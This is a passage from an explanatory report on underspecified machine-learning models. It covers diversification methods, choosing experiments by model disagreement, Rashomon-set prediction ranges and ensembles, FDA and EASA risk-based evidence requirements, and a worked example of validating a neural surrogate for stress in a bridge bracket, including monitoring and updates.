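The unlabelled examples have to suit the DivDis penalty. If birds and backgrounds are unrelated in these examples, a model that recognises birds and one that recognises backgrounds give unrelated answers, and the penalty favours this pair. If most of the waterbirds are on land and most of the landbirds on water, the two models nearly always disagree. Their answers then have high mutual information, so the penalty pushes training away from the correct model. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Unraveling the Key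 Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that accuracy could fall by up to 30 points when the mix of unlabelled examples was wrong for the method. A rival method that rewards disagreement did best with the mix that is bad for DivDis.

Using the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and training five models instead of two did not close the gap. Benoit and colleagues also prove that a diverse set of models can lack a correct one. Suppose two new photographs both show waterbirds, and three models label them (water, land), (land, water) and (land, land). Every pair of models disagrees on at least one photograph, but no model labels both correctly.

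Methods that work on images may not work on other data. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained networks to differ in which examples they treated as similar. On images, these networks clearly beat an ensemble whose members differed only in their random seeds. In language models, neither this method nor three others beat the ordinary ensemble.

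### Choosing the experiment that separates the models

Labelling the cases of most disagreement is also a good way to design experiments. Suppose the engineer has narrowed the valve formulas down to two. Model A predicts a flow of x1, and model B predicts ½·x1 + ½·x2. Each flow measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the engineer averages n measurements and picks the model whose prediction is closer, she will be right about 98 per cent of the time when the gap between the predictions is four standard errors. This requires

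n = (4 × 0.1 / gap)².

| Valve positions (x1, x2) | Model A | Model B | Gap | Measurements needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | no number is enough |
| 0.6, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 64 |
| 0.8, 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 4 |
| 1, 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

The gap matters only relative to the measurement error. If closing the second valve completely made the flow turbulent and the error ten times as large, the last experiment would need 64 measurements, and the one before it would be better. The engineer also has to know which settings are safe.

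Both candidate models may be wrong. If the measured flow at (1, 0) is 3, the result rules out both, and picking the closer one would be a mistake. An error that the models share is harder to detect. If the flow also depends on water temperature and neither model includes it, changing the temperature will never make their predictions differ, so an engineer who chooses experiments only by where the models disagree has no reason to vary the temperature.

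Liu, Peng and colleagues used disagreement within their chemistry emulator to choose its training simulations. The emulator contains four sub-networks, called experts, that each make a prediction. The researchers began with 2,500 plausible states of the atmosphere, from clean forest air in summer to the polar night, and ran one simulation near each. They then generated 16 new candidates near each state, 40,000 in all, and for each state ran the three on which the experts disagreed most. Measuring the disagreement for a candidate took about 16 milliseconds, whereas a full simulation took minutes.

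The researchers compared three ways of choosing 10,000 simulations. The typical error after the first few minutes was 0.0108 when they chose at random from the whole range of conditions, 0.0085 when they chose near the plausible states without using disagreement, and 0.0075 when they also used disagreement. About 70 per cent of the improvement therefore came from knowing which conditions occur together in the real atmosphere. For the 204 most important species, however, all of the improvement came from using disagreement.

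Disagreement was only a rough guide to the emulator's errors, with a correlation of 0.31. Liu and colleagues warn against treating it as a calibrated measure of uncertainty. The researchers also tested the emulator at the same 2,500 states that had guided the sampling, which probably favours the method. Because the new data came from a simulator, training on them could not correct any mistakes in the simulator's chemistry.

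### Keeping several models and reporting the range

When no constraint or experiment can settle the choice, the developer can report what all the acceptable models predict. *Rashomon-set methods* look for the lowest and highest prediction that any model in the near-optimal set gives for a case. For linear models with squared loss, the range has an exact formula. If β̂ is the best list of coefficients and ε the tolerance, the predictions for an input x run over

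β̂·x ± √( ε·xᵀΣ⁻¹x ),

where Σ is the table of average products of the inputs in the data. The range is wide when x differs from the mean in directions that hardly varied in those data.

Suppose the positions of two valves typically differ by 0.01 and are otherwise spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a tolerance of 0.0001. The range is 0.5 ± 0.009 when both valves are half open, and 0 ± 1 when the first is closed and the second fully open. The much wider second range is a warning, and calculating it from the formula requires no new flow measurements.

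For neural networks, developers usually have to settle for an *ensemble* of retrained copies. The spread of an ensemble is only a lower limit on the full range, because training may never reach the models whose predictions differ most. For example, the copies of the valve model that started near zero all learned the same wrong formula. Diversity training can widen the search. Teney and colleagues suggest that the number of distinct models that still fit the data indicates how underspecified the problem is.

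Agreement among copies is weak evidence that they are right, because they share the same data, design and training procedure. Suppose that each copy's error has variance v and that the errors of any two copies have correlation ρ. The average of M copies has an error variance of

v·(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M).

If each copy of a model has error variance v, the average of ten copies with independent errors has error variance 0.1v. If the correlation between the copies' errors is ρ = 0.9, the figure is 0.91v, and even a million copies would reduce it only to 0.9v. The variance between the copies is then (1 − ρ)v, or 0.1v, so a user who treated this spread as a measure of the average's error would underestimate the error variance by a factor of about nine. Averaging also cannot remove a shared dependence on the wrong feature, and Teney and colleagues found that simple ensembles failed completely on the four-picture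 images.

A range of predictions can still be enough to make a decision. Suppose plausible forecasts put the peak of an epidemic at between 6 and 12 per cent of the population. A hospital that has prepared for 15 per cent does not need to know which forecast is right, but one that has prepared for 8 per cent does, so it has a reason to pay for better measurements of the infectious period.

The range also depends on the developer's assumptions about the tolerance and the type of model. In the linear formula, quadrupling the tolerance doubles the width of the range. A tolerance that is too small can exclude the correct model because of noise in the data, and one that is too large can make the range too wide to be useful. If the models are misspecified, the range may not contain the true value.

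## What evidence to require before a model is used

Whether a developer releases one model or reports the predictions of several, someone has to decide if the evidence is good enough for the intended use. Engineers already make such decisions about conventional simulations, and they ask for more than a good average score. In *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering*, Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) call for validation, quantified uncertainty, traceability and monitoring throughout a model's life. Testing every model as fully as possible is impractical, so regulators ask for more evidence where a mistake would do more harm.

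### Evidence in proportion to risk

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers takes this approach in V&V 40, its standard for judging physics-based simulations of medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) uses the same main concepts. It proposes a way to assess AI models that support decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs.

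The developer starts with the *question of interest*, the specific decision that the model will help to make. The developer then defines the *context of use*, which covers what the model will predict, how people will use the output, and what other evidence they will have. The next step is to rate the risk, based on model influence and decision consequence. *Model influence* is the weight of the model's output relative to the other evidence. *Decision consequence* combines the severity and likelihood of harm from a wrong decision. Finally, the developer plans tests that match the risk, carries them out, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate.

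The FDA gives two hypothetical examples of how to rate a model's risk. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so every participant in earlier trials spent 24 hours in hospital after a dose. The developer now wants a model to identify low-risk participants who can go home. The model's influence is high because it alone would decide, and the consequence of a mistake is high because someone could die, so the overall risk is high. Drug B comes in vials, and an AI camera system checks how full each one is. The consequence of a mistake is also high, because a wrong volume could lead to medication errors. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from every batch, so the model's influence is low and the overall risk is medium.

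A second check makes a model less influential only for the errors that the check can catch, so how much the sampling lowers the risk depends on the kind of error. If the camera system misreads every vial, even a small sample will reveal the problem. If 1 per cent of the vials are underfilled and the system misses all of them, a random sample of 20 has only an 18 per cent chance of including an underfilled vial.

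When the evidence is not enough, the developer can add other evidence, test more rigorously, add training data or controls, or change the type of model. Otherwise, the developer has to narrow or abandon the context of use.

The FDA asks for performance measures with confidence intervals, calculated on data independent of the development data, such as data from a different clinical trial. It also asks whether the test data suit the intended use. The draft mentions that "repeatability and/or reproducibility studies" may help quantify uncertainty, which could mean retraining the model or just running the finished one again. Developers have to describe the model's architecture, inputs and training, but do not have to show that what it has learned matches the biology.

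The guidance has no binding force. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026), updated in October, still describes it as a draft.

### What aviation regulators ask for

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks about retraining more directly in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024). The applicant (the company seeking approval) first defines the *operational design domain*, the range of conditions in which the model must work. The range for one condition can depend on another, so the applicant can exclude a combination of values even if each is acceptable alone. The applicant must then provide evidence that the training process is reproducible, including an analysis of how stable the results are when the training data change slightly. EASA suggests considering random starting weights as well. Tests of the trained model should cover every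 pair of operating conditions, inputs outside the domain, and inputs chosen to make the model fail.

These objectives address many of the problems that underspecification causes, but EASA does not say how many copies to train or how much they may differ, and does not explicitly ask applicants to run the stress tests on the copies. An applicant could report that ten copies have almost the same held-out score without ever learning how differently they behave on other data.

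Applicants also have to provide a *generalisation bound*, a limit on how much worse the model may do in operation than in development. One classical bound on this gap is

√( (d·ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n ),

where n is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and d measures the flexibility of the function class. For a neural network, d is usually at least as large as the number of weights. With d = 100,000 and a million examples, the bound is 0.55, so a classifier with no training errors could still be wrong more than half the time. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large networks and suggests bounds based on a large test set instead, like the one that gave a margin of 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 cases. Neither kind limits the error on data from a different source.

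The concept paper also includes explainability objectives, which EASA treats as further support for the claim that a model has no unintended behaviour. Developers still have to work out many of the details. For example, EASA gives no further guidance on how to define the operational design domain, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a method.

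EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue in June, which adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation, and invited comments until 12 August. In November 2025, it had proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. Both were still proposals in September 2026, when EASA (2026) described its plans to a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities.

A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, is writing a more detailed process for developers. Its presentation to American regulators, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), explains that existing standards do not fit because engineers cannot trace a trained network's weights directly to requirements, as they can with the source code of conventional aircraft software. The draft standard therefore covers only supervised models that stop learning before release, and only functions up to assurance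 level C, the middle of five levels, where failure would be major but not catastrophic. The committee hoped to publish in June 2026, but the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December.

| Document | Differences between retrained copies | Behaviour outside the training range | Internal mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft | Suggests repeatability or reproducibility studies | Asks whether the test data suit the intended use | Asks for a description of the design and training only |
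| EASA concept paper, second issue | Asks for a stability analysis, which may include random starting weights | Asks for tests outside the operating domain | Asks for explainability as supporting evidence |
| SAE International and EUROCAE presentation | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Judges the model by its performance |

The presentation lists only the main features of the draft standard, so the standard may still cover the first two points, which the presentation does not mention.

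### Whether approval should require evidence from inside the model

Kelp and colleagues argue that regulators and scientists should examine the internals of Earth-science models. They submitted their white paper in October 2026 to the body planning US space-based Earth science for 2028 to 2037. They call mechanistic interpretability, which traces how a network's internal activity produces its output, a central priority. They also want more research on how training data and fine-tuning affect a model's physical behaviour, more tests under extreme and unfamiliar conditions, and checks of the outputs against physical laws.

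Kelp and colleagues' main reason is that the future climate will include conditions under which models can't yet be tested against observations. A model that predicts ozone from its correlation with temperature may do well today and fail when emissions change. If researchers could trace the calculation inside the model, they might foresee that failure. They add that a language model can at least write out intermediate reasoning, whereas a weather model produces only numbers.

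They also propose a standard for reporting a model's physical behaviour. A developer would state, for example, how closely the model conserves mass, whether a given change in emissions produces the expected change in a pollutant, and how well the model forecasts both ordinary and extreme conditions. The report would also describe how the data were preprocessed, including units and scaling, because nobody can properly test the model without this information. Test data should come from separate places and periods, since random samples from one record often lie so close to the training data that the test is too easy. All of this would be useful even to a regulator with no interest in a network's internals. The proposal would be stronger if it also included the spread between retrained copies, which developers could measure with fairly little computation for fine-tuned models.

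One of the white paper's best examples supports testing outputs more than examining internals. Aurora, a weather model fine-tuned to forecast air pollution, predicts individual pollutants well up to five days ahead. But its forecasts do not preserve the relationship between ozone and the nitrogen oxides. In sunlight, NO₂ splits and helps form ozone, while ozone turns NO back into NO₂. When the two processes balance,

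j·[NO₂] = k·[NO]·[O₃],

where the square brackets mean concentrations, j is the rate at which sunlight splits NO₂, and k is the rate constant of the return reaction. Suppose a model's NO and ozone are each 10 per cent too high and its NO₂ is 10 per cent too low. The value of j that its forecast implies is then 1.1 × 1.1 / 0.9 = 1.34 times the true one, although no single concentration is far off. Researchers can detect this kind of error from the forecasts alone.

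SAE International and EUROCAE take what they call a "performance-based approach" because they consider safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The case for this approach is strong wherever tests can reproduce the conditions of use. A test measures the behaviour that matters, and another laboratory can repeat it without agreeing on what a feature inside the network means. Explanations of a network can also be ambiguous, as the experiments with several valid circuits showed.

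Testing becomes much less practical for very rare failures. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in N hours, testers need about 3N representative hours without a failure. A common target for failures that could destroy an airliner is one in a billion flight hours, which would take about three billion hours of testing. Monitoring in service cannot provide this evidence in time, because passengers would be aboard when the failures occurred. The same limit applies to conventional software, which engineers check partly by reading and tracing the code. This is a good reason to want similar evidence about neural networks.

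Interpretability cannot yet provide evidence that a model will work in conditions where it hasn't been tested. Researchers found a direction in GraphCast that influences the strength of cyclones, but they tested it on storms in today's climate. Nobody knows whether it would have the same effect in a much warmer one, so applying the explanation there is an extrapolation, as the forecast is. For now, internal evidence is most useful for suggesting what to test. For instance, GraphCast's dependence on its computing grid is a reason to check whether it forecasts similar storms equally well at different grid points. If neither tests nor internal evidence can support a use, regulators can refuse to allow it, as the aviation committee has done for functions above level C.

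### A worked example: stress in a bridge bracket

Suppose a road authority receives requests for unusually heavy vehicles to cross a steel bridge. The weakest part is a bracket that supports the deck, and a vehicle may add no more than 200 megapascals (MPa) of stress to it. Engineers can calculate the stress with a *finite-element model*, which divides the bracket into thousands of small pieces and solves the equations of elasticity for all of them. Each calculation takes ten minutes of computing and an hour of an engineer's time. The authority wants to approve the easy cases immediately by using a neural network trained on 5,000 such calculations as a *surrogate*, a fast learned substitute for the simulation.

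The question of interest is whether a given vehicle can cross without overstressing the bracket. The network has six inputs: the vehicle's weight, axle spacing and lane, the air temperature, the bracket's plate thickness, and the stiffness of the bearing the deck slides on. If the network predicts a low enough stress, the vehicle crosses with no further check, so the model's influence is high. An overloaded bracket could crack, so the consequence of a wrong prediction is also high.

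The authority could reduce the network's influence by having an engineer calculate every case and using the network only to sort the requests. It would then need much less evidence about the network. EASA applies the same principle to software tools, which may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their outputs. But calculating every case would use up most of the time the authority hoped to save.

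Only underestimates of stress are dangerous. The engineers allow the network to underestimate the finite-element result by up to 20 MPa, and the finite-element model to underestimate the real stress by up to 15 MPa. They may therefore use the network to approve a vehicle only if the predicted stress is at most 200 − 20 − 15 = 165 MPa. Using the network this way depends on five claims.

| Claim | Test | Pass criterion | What remains assumed |
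|---|---|---|---|
| The network is accurate for ordinary requests | 3,000 new calculations for randomly chosen past requests | No underestimate above 20 MPa | Future requests resemble past ones |
| It is accurate for unusual combinations of inputs | 600 new calculations covering high and low values of every pair of inputs | No underestimate above 20 MPa in any of 29 retrained copies | No combination of three or more inputs causes a new problem |
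| Stress is proportional to weight | Raise the weight by 10% in 500 requests | The prediction rises by 8–12% | The steel stays elastic |
| The finite-element model matches the bracket | Strain gauges on the bracket during 20 crossings by trucks of known weight | No underestimate above 15 MPa | The model is also right at the weld, where a gauge does not fit |
| Unfamiliar requests go to an engineer | 200 requests outside the tested ranges | The software refuses all of them | Staff enter the data correctly |

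If none of the 3,000 randomly chosen cases in the first test exceeds the limit, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such requests would exceed it. The authority, not a statistician, must decide whether that rate is low enough.

The second test is the most likely to expose underspecification. Six inputs form 15 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of high and low values, so ten calculations per combination gives 600 in total. The copies of the network differ only in their random seeds. If one training run in ten produces a faulty network, 29 copies have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. The extra copies add little work because they all use the same 600 calculations.

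Suppose all 29 copies pass the first test with almost equal scores, but six fail the second. Every failure involves a new plate and a stiff bearing. The developers had taken their training cases from inspection records, in which plates became thinner and bearings stiffer as the bridge aged. Let w be the wear of the plate and s the stiffness of the bearing, each on a scale from 0 for new to 1 for old. For one heavy vehicle, the finite-element model gives a stress of

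140 + 10w + 50s,

while one of the faulty copies has learned

140 + 50w + 10s.

The difference is 40·(w − s). In the training data, w and s typically differ by 0.02, so the extra error is only 0.8 MPa. If a repair replaces the plate but keeps the old bearing, w = 0 and s = 1. The network then predicts 150 MPa and the vehicle is approved, although the finite-element model gives 190 MPa and the real stress could be as high as 205 MPa. Checking each input against its own range would not catch this, because both values are within range.

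The authority could release one of the 23 copies that passed. That copy would be acceptable under the tested conditions, but the pipeline would still be underspecified. The developers instead run 300 more calculations in which wear and stiffness vary separately, add them to the training data and train 29 new copies. They also need 600 new test calculations, because they used the first 600 to correct the pipeline. EASA likewise warns that changing a model in response to a test may make the test data unusable for the next round. If all 29 new copies pass every test, the authority can release any one of them, or run them all and use the highest prediction. Using the highest prediction would protect against differences between the copies but not against an error they share.

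None of these tests requires knowledge of the network's internals. The engineers can calculate a reference answer for almost any combination of inputs, including ones that have never occurred on the bridge. Climate scientists have no such reference for the atmosphere of 2100, so the argument for evidence from a model's internals is stronger in climate science.

EASA allows developers of a surrogate to take all their test data from a high-fidelity simulation, but such data show only that the surrogate agrees with the simulation. Here the simulation is the finite-element model, and only the strain gauges provide a comparison with the real bracket. A gauge measures strain, the fraction by which the steel stretches. Multiplying a strain of 0.0006 by the stiffness of steel, 210,000 MPa, gives a stress of 126 MPa. The gauge test cannot cover damage that appears later, and the six inputs do not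 include cracks, so inspectors still have to look for them.

### Monitoring and updates

After release, the engineers can pick 50 approved requests at random each month and run the finite-element model on them. Suppose a new type of trailer causes dangerous underestimates in 2 per cent of approvals. One month's sample has a 64 per cent chance of including at least one, and three months' samples together have a 95 per cent chance. If the authority approves 400 vehicles a month, it could approve about 24 on the basis of dangerous underestimates in those three months. Monitoring can therefore limit the damage from an unforeseen change, but it is a poor substitute for testing the model on changes that engineers can foresee.

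Comparing the network with the finite-element model reveals errors in the network, while permanent strain gauges can reveal that the bracket no longer behaves as the finite-element model predicts. If more requests are refused, the traffic has probably changed. The authority should decide beforehand which results will trigger action. For instance, it could suspend automatic approvals after a single underestimate of more than 20 MPa. The FDA similarly recommends that drug manufacturers plan which measures they will monitor, how often, and what result will lead to new tests.

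Monitoring should also compare new scores with a held-out score from the time of release, because comparing them with a training score can exaggerate the decline. In *Epistemic Compression* (Lukas, 2026), a neural network that predicts deaths in intensive care had an AUC of 0.954 on its training data and 0.760 on patients from later years. Lukas attributes the fall to changes over time, but some of it is probably overfitting, because the first figure comes from data the network had already seen. A simple formula was steadier, scoring 0.733 on the early patients and 0.739 on the later ones, though the network still ranked the later patients slightly better.

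A model whose performance declines is usually retrained on newer data. Retraining produces a different member of the near-optimal set, so the old model's stress-test results do not carry over to it. If the road authority had released one of its 23 passing copies without correcting the pipeline, each yearly update would have had roughly a one in five chance of bringing the fault back, because six of the 29 copies had failed. Over five updates, the chance of at least one faulty version would have been about 69 per cent, and the held-out score would not have revealed the fault. Even for the corrected pipeline, 29 passes out of 29 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 10 per cent, so each new version needs the stress tests too.

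The engineers should also run the old and new versions on the same requests and examine every case where the decision changes. Lukas warns that predictions that flip between versions can undermine doctors' trust, and a permit office would similarly struggle to explain why it refused a vehicle it had approved last month. Some of the test calculations should be new each time, because developers who keep adjusting a pipeline until it passes the same 600 cases will eventually overfit it to those cases.

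Some updates change a model's behaviour without retraining. Developers often compress a finished network so that it runs on smaller hardware, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits. EASA asks applicants to check the effect of such changes and to repeat the performance, stability and robustness tests on the version that will run. A change in preprocessing can be just as serious. If a new data system sends vehicle weights to the bridge network in US tons instead of metric tonnes, every vehicle will appear 10 per cent heavier than it is. If the network expects US tons and receives metric tonnes, every vehicle will appear about 9 per cent lighter, and the network will approve some that it should have sent to an engineer.
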